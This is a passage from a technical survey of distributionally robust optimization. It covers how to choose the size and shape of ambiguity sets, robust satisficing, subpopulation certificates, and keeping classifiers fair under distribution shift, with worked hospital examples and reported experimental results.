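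The size of the ambiguity set is harder to judge when its radius is in abstract units. In the chi-square divergence used earlier, a minority share of 15% corresponds to a radius of about 0.014 and a share of 20% to about 0.056, and the switch to model B occurs at 0.025. A hospital's staff may have an opinion about the shares, but probably not about the radii.

### Sampling error and shift need different radii

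In a random sample of 100 patients from a population with a 10% minority, the minority's share typically differs from the true share by about three percentage points. In a sample of 10,000, it differs by about 0.3 points. An ambiguity set that only has to contain the source distribution can therefore shrink as the developer collects more data, but one that also has to contain the distribution at a hospital with a 50% minority must always extend 40 points from the source.

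Most of the older theory covers only sampling error. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reviews this theory and cites a 2018 result that sets the radius of a Wasserstein ball in proportion to $n^{-1/\max(d,2)}$ for $n$ examples with $d$ features. With ten features, halving the radius takes about 1,000 times as much data. *Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that nobody can improve this rate in general, and gets a tighter set by assuming a causal model in which independent sources of noise generate the features. Other theorists showed that a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough for linear models.

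In all these results the radius goes to zero as the data grow, which makes DRO a defence against overfitting. Some theorists keep the radius fixed, but they measure success by the worst-case loss over the set, not by the loss on the deployment distribution. The usual bounds only get worse as the radius grows, as Li and colleagues point out, so they can't show any benefit from a larger set.

### Fixing an acceptable loss instead of a set

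Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, a method from 2023 that has no ambiguity set. The developer states an acceptable loss $\tau$ on the training data, a little above the lowest achievable one. Training then looks for the model whose loss rises most slowly beyond $\tau$ as the distribution moves away:

$$\min_{\theta,\; k \ge 0} \; k \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \tau + k\, W_1(Q, \hat P) \;\text{ for every distribution } Q$$

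The smallest possible $k$ is called the fragility. The constraint applies to every distribution but permits larger losses at greater distances, so it avoids the useless worst case of an ambiguity set that contains every distribution.

In the running example, we can measure distance by the change in the minority share. Suppose the developer accepts an average loss of up to 0.23 at the current share of 10%. Model B's loss starts at 0.23 and rises by 0.3 per unit of share, so its fragility is 0.3. Model A's loss starts lower, at 0.19, but reaches 1.0 when every patient belongs to the minority, so its fragility is about 0.86. Satisficing therefore selects B. If the developer sets the limit below 0.23, only A can qualify. The developer has to decide whether to accept 0.04 more average loss today in exchange for robustness, which may be easier than guessing the patient mix of an unknown hospital.

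### What a larger radius buys

Li and colleagues bound how much a trained model's loss on the deployment distribution exceeds the lowest loss that any model could achieve there. Let $D$ be the Wasserstein distance between the source and deployment distributions, and let $L$ be the steepest slope of the loss with respect to the data, over all models under consideration. Two terms of the bound depend on the method:

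| Method | Cost of the shift | Penalty for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | $L D$ | 0 |
| DRO with radius $r$ | $L \max(D - r,\, 0)$ | $\Lambda_r$ |
| Robust satisficing | $k D$ | $\varepsilon$ |

For DRO, only the part of the shift beyond the ambiguity set counts. The penalty $\Lambda_r$ is the worst-case loss over the set minus the source loss, both for the model that is best on the source, and it grows with the radius. Satisficing counts the whole distance but multiplies it by the fragility $k$, which is at most $L$. Its penalty $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss $\tau$ minus the lowest achievable training loss, so raising $\tau$ lowers $k$ but raises $\varepsilon$.

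Each bound has two further terms. One is the difference between the lowest achievable loss on the source distribution and the lowest on the deployment distribution, which no training method can change. The other is sampling error, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the number of features. Li and colleagues avoid the slow rate of the older results by tracking how far the sample's average losses are from the true ones, rather than how far the sample is from the source distribution. They assume that the data and losses are bounded.

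The table shows when a larger radius helps. A distribution at distance $r$ can raise the loss by at most $Lr$, so $\Lambda_r$ is at most $Lr$. Until the set includes the deployment distribution, DRO's two terms add up to no more than ERM's, and they add up to less whenever the best source model is less sensitive than the steepest slope allows. After that, increasing the radius further adds to the penalty without any benefit.

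These are upper bounds, so a method with a smaller bound doesn't necessarily have a smaller loss. In an example from the same paper, every source case is the number 1, a model is a number $x$ between 0 and 1, and its loss on a case $z$ is $|1 - xz|$. ERM chooses $x = 1$, and so does DRO with a radius of 0.5, so DRO's ambiguity set adds no robustness here. Satisficing with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ chooses $x = 0.4$. If every deployment case is 3, ERM and DRO both have a loss of 2, while satisficing has a loss of 0.2. Without a shift, the losses are 0 for ERM and DRO and 0.6 for satisficing.

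### Knowing the size of a shift or its direction

If the shift could be anything, the training data alone cannot determine $r$ or $\tau$, so Li and colleagues ask what a developer should do with partial knowledge.

Suppose the developer knows how far away the deployment distribution is, but not in which direction. Setting the DRO radius to that distance removes the extra loss from the shift. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set $\tau$ to the ERM model's worst loss over the same ball. The two penalties are then about equal in large samples, but DRO does better in this comparison because satisficing still has the term $kD$.

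Li and colleagues tested this on a version of the newsvendor problem with two products, where a shortage costs 3 per unit of one product and 5 per unit of the other, and leftovers cost 1 per unit. Over 500 random directions of shift, DRO generally had a lower loss than satisficing. Satisficing did worse than ERM overall and fell further behind as the shift grew. DRO gained most when demand rose for the product with the more expensive shortages, because its solution stocked extra units of that product. They had to restrict the ambiguity set to normal distributions with different means, because DRO with the full Wasserstein ball gives the same answer as ERM in this problem.

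Now suppose the developer knows the direction but has to guess the distance. A hospital group might expect older patients at its new sites without knowing how much older. The DRO radius becomes the guessed distance $D'$, and $\tau$ becomes the ERM model's loss at the guessed distribution. Satisficing then has the smaller penalty, because DRO also guards against every other direction. Its cost of the shift is smaller too if the guess is far enough below the truth:

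$$\frac{D'}{D} \le 1 - \frac{k}{L}$$

If the fragility is half the steepest slope, for example, satisficing has the better bound when the true shift is at least twice the guess. If the guess is correct or too high, DRO's bound adds nothing for the shift but has a larger penalty, and the bounds don't determine which method is better.

In a larger simulation, ten stores ordered stock before demand rose. The true rise was about 1.3 units per store if spread evenly, on an average demand of 20. When the guess was much too low, satisficing had lower total costs than DRO, and both robust methods generally beat ERM. When the guess was too high, the result depended on the price of stock. At 5 per unit, compared with 30 for an emergency order, DRO overstocked so heavily that it did much worse than ERM. At 20 per unit, DRO ordered more cautiously and could beat satisficing. Li and colleagues acknowledge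 that their rules for turning a guess into $r$ or $\tau$ may not be the best ones, so the results partly reflect those rules rather than the methods themselves.

### Using known averages

Developers may know some averages for the deployment population, such as its mean age from a census. Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, use such averages to move the centre of the ambiguity set. Among all distributions with the known averages, they choose as the new centre the one with the smallest KL divergence from the training data.

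For example, suppose the training patients are aged 50, 60 and 70 in equal numbers, and the mean age in the target population is 55. The closest distribution with that mean gives the three ages probabilities of 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6%. Each additional ten years multiplies the probability by about 0.43. With more features, the weights are exponential in a combination of the features whose averages are known.

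A ball around this new centre then only has to cover sampling error. Sutter and colleagues prove that the chance of the true loss exceeding the DRO problem's optimal value falls roughly like $e^{-rn}$ for a radius $r$ and $n$ examples. They also prove that no other method with this guarantee gives a smaller upper bound on the loss in the limit. These results hold for large samples, so in practice developers usually choose the radius by cross-validation, training on part of the data and testing on the rest.

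One test of the method used records of 303 people, some with heart disease. The model was trained on 20 patients drawn from the oldest fifth of the men, and at some radii its error rate was close to that of a model trained on all 303 records. However, the method was also given the average of every feature and of the label in the full data set, to within 0.001. The guarantee applies to the reconstructed distribution, which may differ from the real population even if the averages match.

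### Changing the shape of the set

A ball extends equally far in all directions, so it may have to be large to cover a shift in one of them. Ohnemus, Fochesato and colleagues (2025), in *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets*, learn how heavily to weight movement in each direction when measuring distance. They first set the radius by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the training data with replacement, measuring how far each is from the original data, and choosing a radius that covers, say, 90% of them. They then adjust the weights by gradient descent to lower the worst-case loss, with a penalty if too few of the resamples stay inside the set.

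In tests with three financial assets and 50 different true distributions, the reshaped sets led to better portfolios on average, especially with little data. Without the penalty, the set could shrink until it excluded the true distribution. Ohnemus and colleagues have no proof that bootstrapping gives the intended coverage. Their method is also a poor fit for an unknown shift, because it resamples only from the source. The method restricts movement most in the directions that raise the loss most, which is where a real shift would do the most harm.

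Outcomes from the place of deployment give better information about shape. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts with a model that predicts a whole distribution for a single number, such as the length of a power cut. For each outcome in a held-out set, the method calculates the probability the model gave to that value or anything lower. If the model is right, half of these probabilities are below 0.5, 30% are below 0.3, and so on. If half of the outcomes fall below the model's 30th percentile, its predictions are too high, and the method moves its median down to that percentile.

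Zhou and colleagues apply this correction to every distribution in the ambiguity set, which moves the centre and changes how the set measures distance. To cover the true distribution with probability $1 - \alpha$, the radius has to be

$$\Delta \left[ r_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\alpha)}{2m}} \right]$$

where $\Delta$ is the range of possible outcomes, $r_n$ bounds the error in the estimated correction, and $m$ is the number of scenarios drawn from the model. For power cuts of up to 48 hours, 90% coverage and 1,000 scenarios, the second term contributes about two hours. More computation can reduce it as far as needed, but only more held-out outcomes can reduce the first term. Retraining the model doesn't always achieve the same, because a type of model that can't represent the true distribution stays a fixed distance away from it, and the radius can't go below that distance.

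Zhou and colleagues tested the method on outage records from an Indianapolis utility, fitting a model to data from 2014 to 2016 and making monthly decisions from 2017 onwards. Over most of that period, the corrected sets led to lower and steadier losses, relative to decisions made with perfect foresight, than ordinary Wasserstein balls around the old model or a retrained one. But the method needs labelled outcomes from the new conditions, so a hospital could use it only after opening. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) also relies on observed outcomes, setting the radius at a high quantile of the forecast errors expected under current conditions.

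### Sets that tolerate outliers

A developer may expect most patients at a new hospital to resemble the old ones, with a few who could be anything. The matching ambiguity set contains every mixture of a share $1 - \varepsilon$ from the source and a share $\varepsilon$ from an arbitrary distribution. Its worst-case loss is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \varepsilon \max_{z} \ell(z)$$

In the running example, this favours model B once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 7.4%, because the arbitrary patients could then raise the minority's share above one sixth. Unlike a radius, $\varepsilon$ has a plain meaning. But if the loss has no upper limit, the second term is infinite for any positive $\varepsilon$.

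Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, solve this by confining the arbitrary share to a region that holds most of the source distribution. They use one part of the data to fit the region's shape, typically an ellipsoid, and another part to set its size. They enlarge the region until the fraction of this second part inside it exceeds the target by a safety margin. With 1,000 cases in the second part and 95% confidence, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points, so they can guarantee that the region holds at least a given share of the source only for shares up to about 95.7%. They bound the loss from cases outside the region separately, using quantities that nobody can measure before deployment.

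The training data don't determine $\varepsilon$ either, so Chen and colleagues choose it by validation on an artificial shift. To predict Californian house prices, they trained linear models on the eastern half of the data, chose $\varepsilon$ by holding out geographic blocks within that half, and tested on the westernmost fifth. Their method's average error was about \$107,000, compared with \$123,000 for Wasserstein DRO, \$127,000 for ERM and \$130,000 for CVaR.

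They also added an outlier term to Group DRO and tested it on CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or not. Each group contains comments that mention the same identity and have the same true label.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| CVaR | 83.5% | 23.0% |
| Chi-square DRO | 79.8% | 24.7% |
| Group DRO | 77.0% | 45.6% |
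| Group DRO with outlier term | 82.8% | 51.6% |

The outlier term improved both measures over plain Group DRO. However, the classifiers were linear, and even the best worst-group accuracy was barely above the roughly 50% that random guessing between two labels would achieve in every group.

### How much shift can a trained model bear?

All these methods require the developer to choose the size of the ambiguity set before training. A developer can instead set the highest acceptable loss for a finished model and calculate how large a shift would push its loss past that limit. This works for any model, including those too large or too costly to train with DRO.

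*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) measures the shift by the size of a subpopulation. The developer chooses attributes such as age, race and region. The certificate $\alpha^\star$ is the smallest fraction of the population for which every subpopulation of at least that size, defined by those attributes, has an acceptable average loss. A small $\alpha^\star$ means the model works even for small groups.

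Suppose the highest acceptable loss in the running example is 0.4. Model A's average loss over the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ is $0.1 + 0.09/\alpha$ as long as $\alpha$ is at least 10%. This average equals 0.4 when $\alpha$ is 30%, so model A's certificate is 30%. Model B's average is $0.2 + 0.03/\alpha$, which gives a certificate of 15%. Model A stays acceptable up to a minority share of one third of patients, and model B up to two thirds.

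With real data, the procedure replaces each patient's observed loss with the expected loss for patients with the same attributes, as Duchi and colleagues do in training. It estimates this from labelled data that played no part in training the model:

1. Divide the data into several parts and set one aside.
2. On the other parts, train a second model to predict the first model's loss from the attributes, and find the cutoff for the highest fraction $\alpha$ of predicted losses.
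3. On the part set aside, calculate the CVaR of the predicted losses. Then correct it by the average difference between actual and predicted losses among patients above the cutoff, weighted by $1/\alpha$ times their share of the data.
4. Repeat with each part in turn and average the results.

The correction in step 3 removes most of the error that comes from an imperfect second model, so the estimate's error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ even when the second model learns more slowly, and the developer gets a confidence interval. To find $\alpha^\star$, Li, Namkoong and Xia use the uncorrected estimate and repeatedly halve the range of possible fractions. This works because the worst-case loss can only fall as $\alpha$ grows.

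The procedure was tested on models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from the records of 4,788 patients. Linear regression did about as well as more complex models at every subpopulation size, which is a reason to prefer the simpler model. But all the models did much worse on the worst-off 5% of patients, with squared errors up to six times their average.

In a second test, Li, Namkoong and Xia examined whether the procedure could choose a model for future data. They evaluated four classifiers that sort satellite images into 62 categories of land use, first on images taken up to 2013 and then on images from 2016 to 2018. One classifier, CLIP WiSE-FT, started from a model trained on 400 million captioned images, and the other three started from models trained on ImageNet.

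| Classifier | Loss, to 2013 | Loss, 2016–2018 | Accuracy, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP WiSE-FT | 2.78 | 2.84 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, ERM | 2.78 | 3.50 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, IRM | 2.44 | 2.94 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 3.55 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

The DenseNet trained with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a method that favours features with the same relation to the label in every environment, had the lowest average loss on the earlier images. CLIP WiSE-FT had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, by a margin that grew as the subpopulations got smaller, and it performed best on the later images. Its average loss there was only slightly lower than the IRM model's, but its loss in Africa was 3.08, compared with 4.46 for the IRM model.

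This is encouraging, but it is one comparison of four classifiers. The certificate also didn't formally cover it, because photographs from 2017 are not a subpopulation of those from before 2014. Like other methods based on reweighting, the procedure can't test a model on cases unlike any in the data. Its results also depend on which attributes define the subpopulations. When Li, Namkoong and Xia added the true land-use category to the location, date and weather data, the worst-case losses of all four classifiers rose considerably.

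## How can fairness be kept across a whole ambiguity set?

A model can have a low worst-case loss and still be unfair. For example, a model that predicted a disease perfectly would have no loss in any group, but it would violate demographic parity if the disease were more common in one group than in another. Developers who want fairness therefore impose it separately, usually by limiting the gap between groups on the source data, but that gap can widen when the data change.

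Suppose a model refers every patient over 65, and half of each group is over 65. Both groups then have a positive rate of 50%. At a new hospital, half of the majority but only 20% of the minority are over 65, so the same model's positive rates for the two groups differ by 30 percentage points.

A change in the data that makes a classifier unfair can be hard to notice. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) examined a classifier trained with a standard fairness method on COMPAS, a collection of criminal records used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The gap in positive rates between Black and white defendants was at most 0.02 on the training data. When they gave the same records different weights, the gap rose to at least 0.2, although each feature's distribution looked almost the same.

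A fairness requirement that is meant to survive a shift has to hold for every distribution in the ambiguity set. The training problem becomes

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; X, Y)] \quad \text{such that} \quad \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \Delta(\theta; Q) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\Delta(\theta; Q)$ is the model's unfairness under $Q$, for example the gap in positive rates. The two maximizations are separate, so the distribution with the highest loss need not be the one where the model is most unfair.

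A developer could also train a robust model first and then adjust its predictions to make them fair. Barrainkua and colleagues warn that handling the two goals separately can produce a worse solution, and an adjustment made on source data ensures fairness only on the source.

The fairness constraint is harder to handle than the worst-case loss. The duality formulas in the earlier sections rely on the expected loss being linear in $Q$, but a group's positive rate is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both change with $Q$. It is the share of all patients who belong to the group and get a positive prediction, divided by the share who belong to the group. Like the 0-1 loss, the gap jumps when a patient's score crosses the decision threshold, so it has no useful gradient.

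### Holding the proportions fixed

*A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) removes the ratio by restricting the ambiguity set to a Wasserstein ball that contains only distributions in which every combination of group and label is as common as in the source data. The denominators are then constants, so the gap is a difference between two ordinary expectations.

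They aim for equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires groups to have the same true positive rate. To avoid the jumps at the threshold, they compare the average logarithm of the predicted probability among sick patients. The training problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] + \eta \, \big| \mathbb{E}_Q[\log h_\theta(X) \mid G{=}1, Y{=}1] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log h_\theta(X) \mid G{=}0, Y{=}1] \big| \Big\}$$

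where $h_\theta(X)$ is the predicted probability of disease from a logistic regression and $\eta$ is the strength of the penalty. Unfairness is thus a penalty here and not a constraint, so the developer can't specify the largest acceptable gap.

The problem is convex as long as $\eta \le s$ for both groups, where $s$ is the share of the data made up by a group's sick patients. A sick patient's loss is $-\log h_\theta(X)$, so the penalty only changes how much weight sick patients get. Their weight becomes $1 + \eta/s$ in the group with the higher loss and $1 - \eta/s$ in the group with the lower loss. The condition keeps the second weight from becoming negative, which would make the problem non-convex. It also means that the penalty can at most double the weight of the sick patients in the worse-off group.

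The Wasserstein distance in this method includes a penalty for changing a patient's recorded group or label. If that penalty is finite, the ball also covers some recording errors, provided they leave the totals unchanged.

Taskesen and colleagues trained their classifiers on 150 examples from each of four public data sets. Adult contains US census records, and the task is to predict income. The gap in the table is the difference in true positive rates.

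| | Logistic regression, accuracy / gap | With fairness penalty | With penalty and Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 78% / 0.08 | 78% / 0.08 | 78% / 0.03 |
| Adult | 80% / 0.08 | 80% / 0.06 | 79% / 0.06 |
| COMPAS | 65% / 0.25 | 65% / 0.24 | 58% / 0.11 |
| Arrhythmia | 63% / 0.17 | 62% / 0.12 | 61% / 0.07 |

The ball reduced the gap on three of the four data sets, but it also lowered accuracy on COMPAS by seven percentage points. An older fair classifier that uses no ambiguity set did almost as well on COMPAS (58% accuracy, gap of 0.12) and Arrhythmia (61% accuracy, gap of 0.08). The test data came from the same sources as the training data, so the results show some protection against chance variation in a small sample, but not how the method performs under a real shift.

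In *Wasserstein Robust Classification with Fairness Constraints*, Wang, Nguyen and Hanasusanto (2021) replace the penalty with a constraint on the worst-case gap in true positive rates. They use the type-$\infty$ ball, which also underlies adversarial training. The exact problem contains binary variables and is slow to solve for large data sets, so they provide a convex approximation based on the hinge loss. They report better fairness with a negligible loss of accuracy.

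Taskesen and colleagues mention other designs. One builds the fairness constraints into the ambiguity set itself, and another uses a set of distributions to represent errors in the recorded group memberships.

### Fairness under every reweighting

Mandal and colleagues keep the training examples fixed and allow any non-negative weights on them that sum to 1. Group proportions can therefore change, so the gap again contains the ratio. Once the groups' shares are fixed, the gap is linear in the weights, and a linear program finds the most unfair weighting. The algorithm solves this program for each set of shares on a grid and keeps the worst result.

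Training has an outer loop for the loss and an inner loop for fairness. The outer loop works as follows:

1. Start with equal weights on all examples.
2. Find a classifier that has a low loss under the current weights and is fair under every weighting.
3. Raise the weights of the examples with high losses, and rescale.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The final classifier picks one of the classifiers found along the way at random for each prediction.

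In the inner loop of step 2, the algorithm looks for the weighting under which the current classifier is most unfair. If the fairness gap is above the limit, it raises the penalty on positive predictions for the favoured group and lowers it for the other, in proportion to each person's weight. It then retrains the classifier using these penalties and all those from earlier rounds, and repeats the search.

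Mandal and colleagues prove that enough rounds bring the gap below $2\varepsilon$ for every weighting. This guarantee is too strong, because some weightings put half of the weight on one majority patient and half on one minority patient. The gap is then the difference between those patients' chances of a positive prediction. If it has to be small for every such pair, everyone in the training data must have nearly the same chance of a positive prediction, whatever their test results. The set has no radius, so it contains every weighting and, as with the worst-case loss, leaves only a useless model.

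The version they tested is far from the one in the proof. For a limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 1,280 training examples, the proof requires more than four million rounds of the inner loop, but they ran five for demographic parity and ten for equalized odds. They also capped the fairness costs at 1, while the proof uses 30. The trained classifiers are therefore not constant, but the guarantee doesn't cover them, and the evidence for them is experimental.

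Mandal and colleagues used four data sets of about 2,000 examples each:

| Data set | Prediction | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Men and women |
| Communities and Crime | High rate of violent crime in a community | Majority white or not |
| Law School | Passing the bar exam | White or not |
| COMPAS | Reoffending | White and Black |

They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression and three standard fair classifiers. For each trained model, they searched for the most unfair reweighting of the test data in which every weight stays within a fraction $c$ of its original value and each group keeps its share of the total weight. As $c$ grew, the fairness gap between groups grew more slowly for their method than for the others on most data sets, under both demographic parity and equalized odds. Their method's accuracy on the unweighted test data was lower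 by at most 5% to 10%. Without reweighting, its fairness gap was about the same as those of the other fair classifiers, except on COMPAS, where the difference reached 12%.

### How far unfairness can grow

The test by Mandal and colleagues limits the weights, and with such a limit we can work out how much the gap can grow for any model. Let $a_g$ be the positive rate of group $g$. To raise it, an adversary increases the weight of the group's positive predictions and reduces the weight of its negative ones. The group's total weight has to stay the same, so whichever kind of prediction is rarer reaches the limit $c$ first. The rate can therefore rise or fall by at most $c$ times the smaller of $a_g$ and $1 - a_g$, and

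$$\Delta_{\text{new}} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{source}} + c\,\big[\min(a_0, 1-a_0) + \min(a_1, 1-a_1)\big] \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{source}} + c$$

Changing people's weights by up to 20% can create a gap of 0.2 between groups if a model refers half of each group, but only 0.04 if it refers 10% of each. With the groups' shares fixed, raising the gap on COMPAS from 0.02 to 0.2 requires changing at least one person's weight by 18% or more.

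A similar bound covers patients unlike any in the training data. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A group's positive rate can change by at most the total variation distance between its old and new feature distributions, so the gap between the two groups' rates grows by at most the sum of their distances.

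A limit on the Wasserstein distance alone gives no such bound. Suppose the model refers every patient over 65, and most minority patients are a few days short of their 65th birthday. Moving them all across the threshold requires only a tiny Wasserstein distance, but it raises the group's positive rate from near zero to near one. To bound the gap over a Wasserstein ball, we also need to know how many patients are close to the decision boundary.

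### Auditing a trained model

An audit can count those patients. Taskesen and colleagues and, more generally, Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, calculate the worst-case gap of a finished classifier over a Wasserstein ball. Ehyaei and colleagues treat the recorded groups and labels as certain, so the adversary can only move patients' other features. The audit has four steps:

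1. For each patient, calculate the distance to the nearest point where the prediction would change.
2. List the changes that would widen the gap in one direction, which are negative predictions in group 0 that could become positive and positive ones in group 1 that could become negative.
3. Divide the effect of each change on the gap by its cost in distance. Make the changes in order, best ratio first, until the radius is used up.
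4. Repeat with the groups swapped, and report the larger gap.

Once the distances are known, the calculation takes little more time than sorting the patients.

Suppose a model refers half of 90 majority patients and half of 10 minority patients, so the gap in referral rates is zero. Two of the referred minority patients are 0.1 units above the threshold on a test, and several majority patients are 0.1 units below it. Moving any one of these patients across the threshold uses $0.1/100 = 0.001$ of the radius, but it changes the majority's rate by only $1/90$, or 0.011, compared with $1/10$ for the minority's. With a radius of 0.002, the adversary moves the two minority patients below the threshold and creates a gap of 0.2.

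Small groups are therefore hard to protect. With a type-$\infty$ ball, in which no patient moves further than $r$, Ehyaei and colleagues show that the worst-case gap is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\Delta_{\text{source}} + \frac{P(\text{distance to the boundary} < r)}{\min\{P(G=0),\, P(G=1)\}} \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

If the minority makes up 10% of patients and only 1% of all patients are within $r$ of the boundary, the second term is already 0.1.

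The possible gap also grows quickly at small radii when there are patients right up to the boundary. With $p = 1$, moving everyone within a distance $d$ across the boundary changes a number of predictions proportional to $d$. Each of these patients moves up to $d$, so the total distance moved is proportional to $d^2$. The increase in the gap is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{r}$, and shrinking the radius by a factor of 100 reduces the increase only by a factor of 10. If no patients are near the boundary, the increase is at most proportional to $r$.

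An audit has to work from a sample, and measured fairness varies a lot between samples. If a sample of 1,000 patients includes 100 from the minority, 20 of whom are sick, one more missed case lowers the minority's true positive rate by five percentage points. Ehyaei and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 1,000 people from each of several public data sets and found that the measured fairness gaps varied widely, even with the same trained model.

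With high probability, the worst-case fairness gap over a ball around a large enough sample is provably at least the true gap in the population the sample came from. For $n$ examples, the radius has to be larger than $\alpha/\sqrt{n}$, where the constant $\alpha$ depends on the type of model and the confidence level. As stated, this guarantee covers only sampling error, so for a hospital with different patients the radius also has to include the size of the shift.

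Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on 1,000 home equity credit applications each and audited them with a radius of 0.01. The worst-case gap was usually above the gap on the full data set, as it should be. The theorem may not explain this success, because with this radius and sample size it applies only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.32, and the general formula for $\alpha$ used in the proof starts with a factor of 48.

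The distances can also be wrong. A simple formula gives them exactly for a linear classifier, but for a neural network the audit has to search for the nearest point on a curved boundary. If the search finds a more distant point, the audit overestimates the distance and reports a worst-case gap that is too small.

Taskesen and colleagues also calculate the smallest fairness gap for any distribution in the ball. If a regulator finds that even this gap is well above zero, the company that built the model can't blame the result on a slightly unlucky choice of test data.

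### When the proportions change

Both audits and the training method of Taskesen and colleagues keep the proportions of groups and labels fixed, and Mandal and colleagues keep the group proportions fixed in their tests. But a different mix of patients is one of the most predictable changes when a model moves to a new hospital.

Equal opportunity compares groups' true positive rates, which don't depend on how many sick patients each group has. A certificate for equal opportunity therefore stays valid at any mix of groups, provided that the distribution of patients within each combination of group and label shifts by no more than the radius allows.

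Demographic parity, by contrast, can fail when only the share of sick patients in a group changes. Suppose a model refers 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and 20% of each group is sick, so both groups have a positive rate of 26%. If half of the minority patients at a new hospital are sick, their positive rate rises to 50%, and the gap between the groups is 0.24. Sick and healthy patients look the same as before, but no ball with fixed proportions contains this distribution, however large its radius. Guarantees about the loss over such a ball can also fail when proportions change, since a larger minority share raises model A's average loss.

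Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, do the opposite. They let the groups' shares vary and hold everything within each group fixed. If $p$ is the share of group 1, the model's overall positive rate is

$$(1-p)\,a_0 + p\,a_1 = a_0 + p\,(a_1 - a_0)$$

The overall positive rate is linear in $p$, and its slope is the difference between the groups' positive rates. The overall rate is therefore the same for every mix of groups exactly when the model satisfies demographic parity. In their example, a model gives positive predictions to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The overall rate is $0.8 - 0.4p$, which falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as group 1's share $p$ rises from 0 to 1. The largest possible change, 0.4, equals the demographic parity gap.

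This affects hospital planning because the model would send 60% of patients to a specialist clinic where the groups are equally large, and 76% where group 1 makes up a tenth of patients.

Equal opportunity can be interpreted similarly. When only the mix of groups among sick patients varies, the overall true positive rate stays constant exactly when the groups have equal true positive rates. Taturyan and colleagues also show that individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar predictions, amounts to stability when each person's features change slightly.

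These results describe familiar requirements in a new way, and a model trained for stability alone would be the same as one trained for demographic parity. Taturyan and colleagues therefore add a target $t$ for the overall positive rate. A model that refers nobody satisfies demographic parity perfectly, and the target rules it out. They limit the average squared distance from the target over a range of possible shares:

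$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[(a_0 + p(a_1 - a_0) - t)^2\big] = (a_1 - a_0)^2\,\text{Var}(p) + \big(\text{average rate} - t\big)^2 \;\le\; \delta$$

One term on the right side measures the gap and the other measures how far the average rate is from the target. If every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the example model has an average rate of 0.6. With a target of 0.5, the gap term is 0.013 and the target term is 0.01.

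Their training method, STABLE, has three steps:

1. Choose 30 different values of $p$ at random, and train a logistic regression on the data reweighted to each of them.
2. Calculate the positive rate of each model at many values of $p$.
3. Find the weighted average of the models that has the lowest loss, measured as the average of the separate models' losses, among those that meet the limit $\delta$.

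The method adds a model that always predicts positive and one that always predicts negative. Mixing these two in the right proportion gives everyone the same chance $t$ of a positive prediction, so a solution always exists. The last step is a convex problem that standard software solves quickly.

With enough data, the method guarantees an overall rate close to the target for every mix of groups in the range. If all shares are equally likely and $\delta = 0.0001$, the rate is within 0.028 of the target even at a hospital where everyone belongs to the same group. The guarantee assumes that nothing changes within the groups.

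### Comparison with DRO

Taturyan and colleagues argue that an ordinary KL ball is a poor way to prepare for a change in group shares. To cover every share from 10% to 90%, the ball needs a radius of at least 0.37 if the two groups are equally large in the training data, and 1.15 if one group makes up only 20% of it. Balls this large also contain many distributions that change more than the group shares. For example, a classifier that is wrong about 20% of the patients in each group has the same error rate at any mix of groups. Its worst-case error over a KL ball with a radius of 0.37 is about 59%, because the ball includes distributions in which the patients it misclassifies are more common within each group.

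Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that Group DRO is a closer competitor. With two groups, its ambiguity set is exactly the family of distributions that STABLE considers. But Group DRO limits the loss while STABLE limits the positive rate, and success at one doesn't imply success at the other. They add that Group DRO has no natural counterpart to their version for equal opportunity, where the mix of groups changes only among people with a positive label. That is true when the groups are defined by the protected attribute alone. If each combination of attribute and label is a separate group, as with the birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, Group DRO's set includes those shifts too.

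In experiments on Adult and COMPAS, STABLE's positive rate stayed much closer to the target than any other method's as the groups' shares changed. The comparison favours STABLE, because the competing fair classifiers weren't trained to reach the target. The shift was also simulated by reweighting, so it had exactly the form that the method assumes. A variant of STABLE with a DRO objective also had an almost constant positive rate, but at the wrong level.

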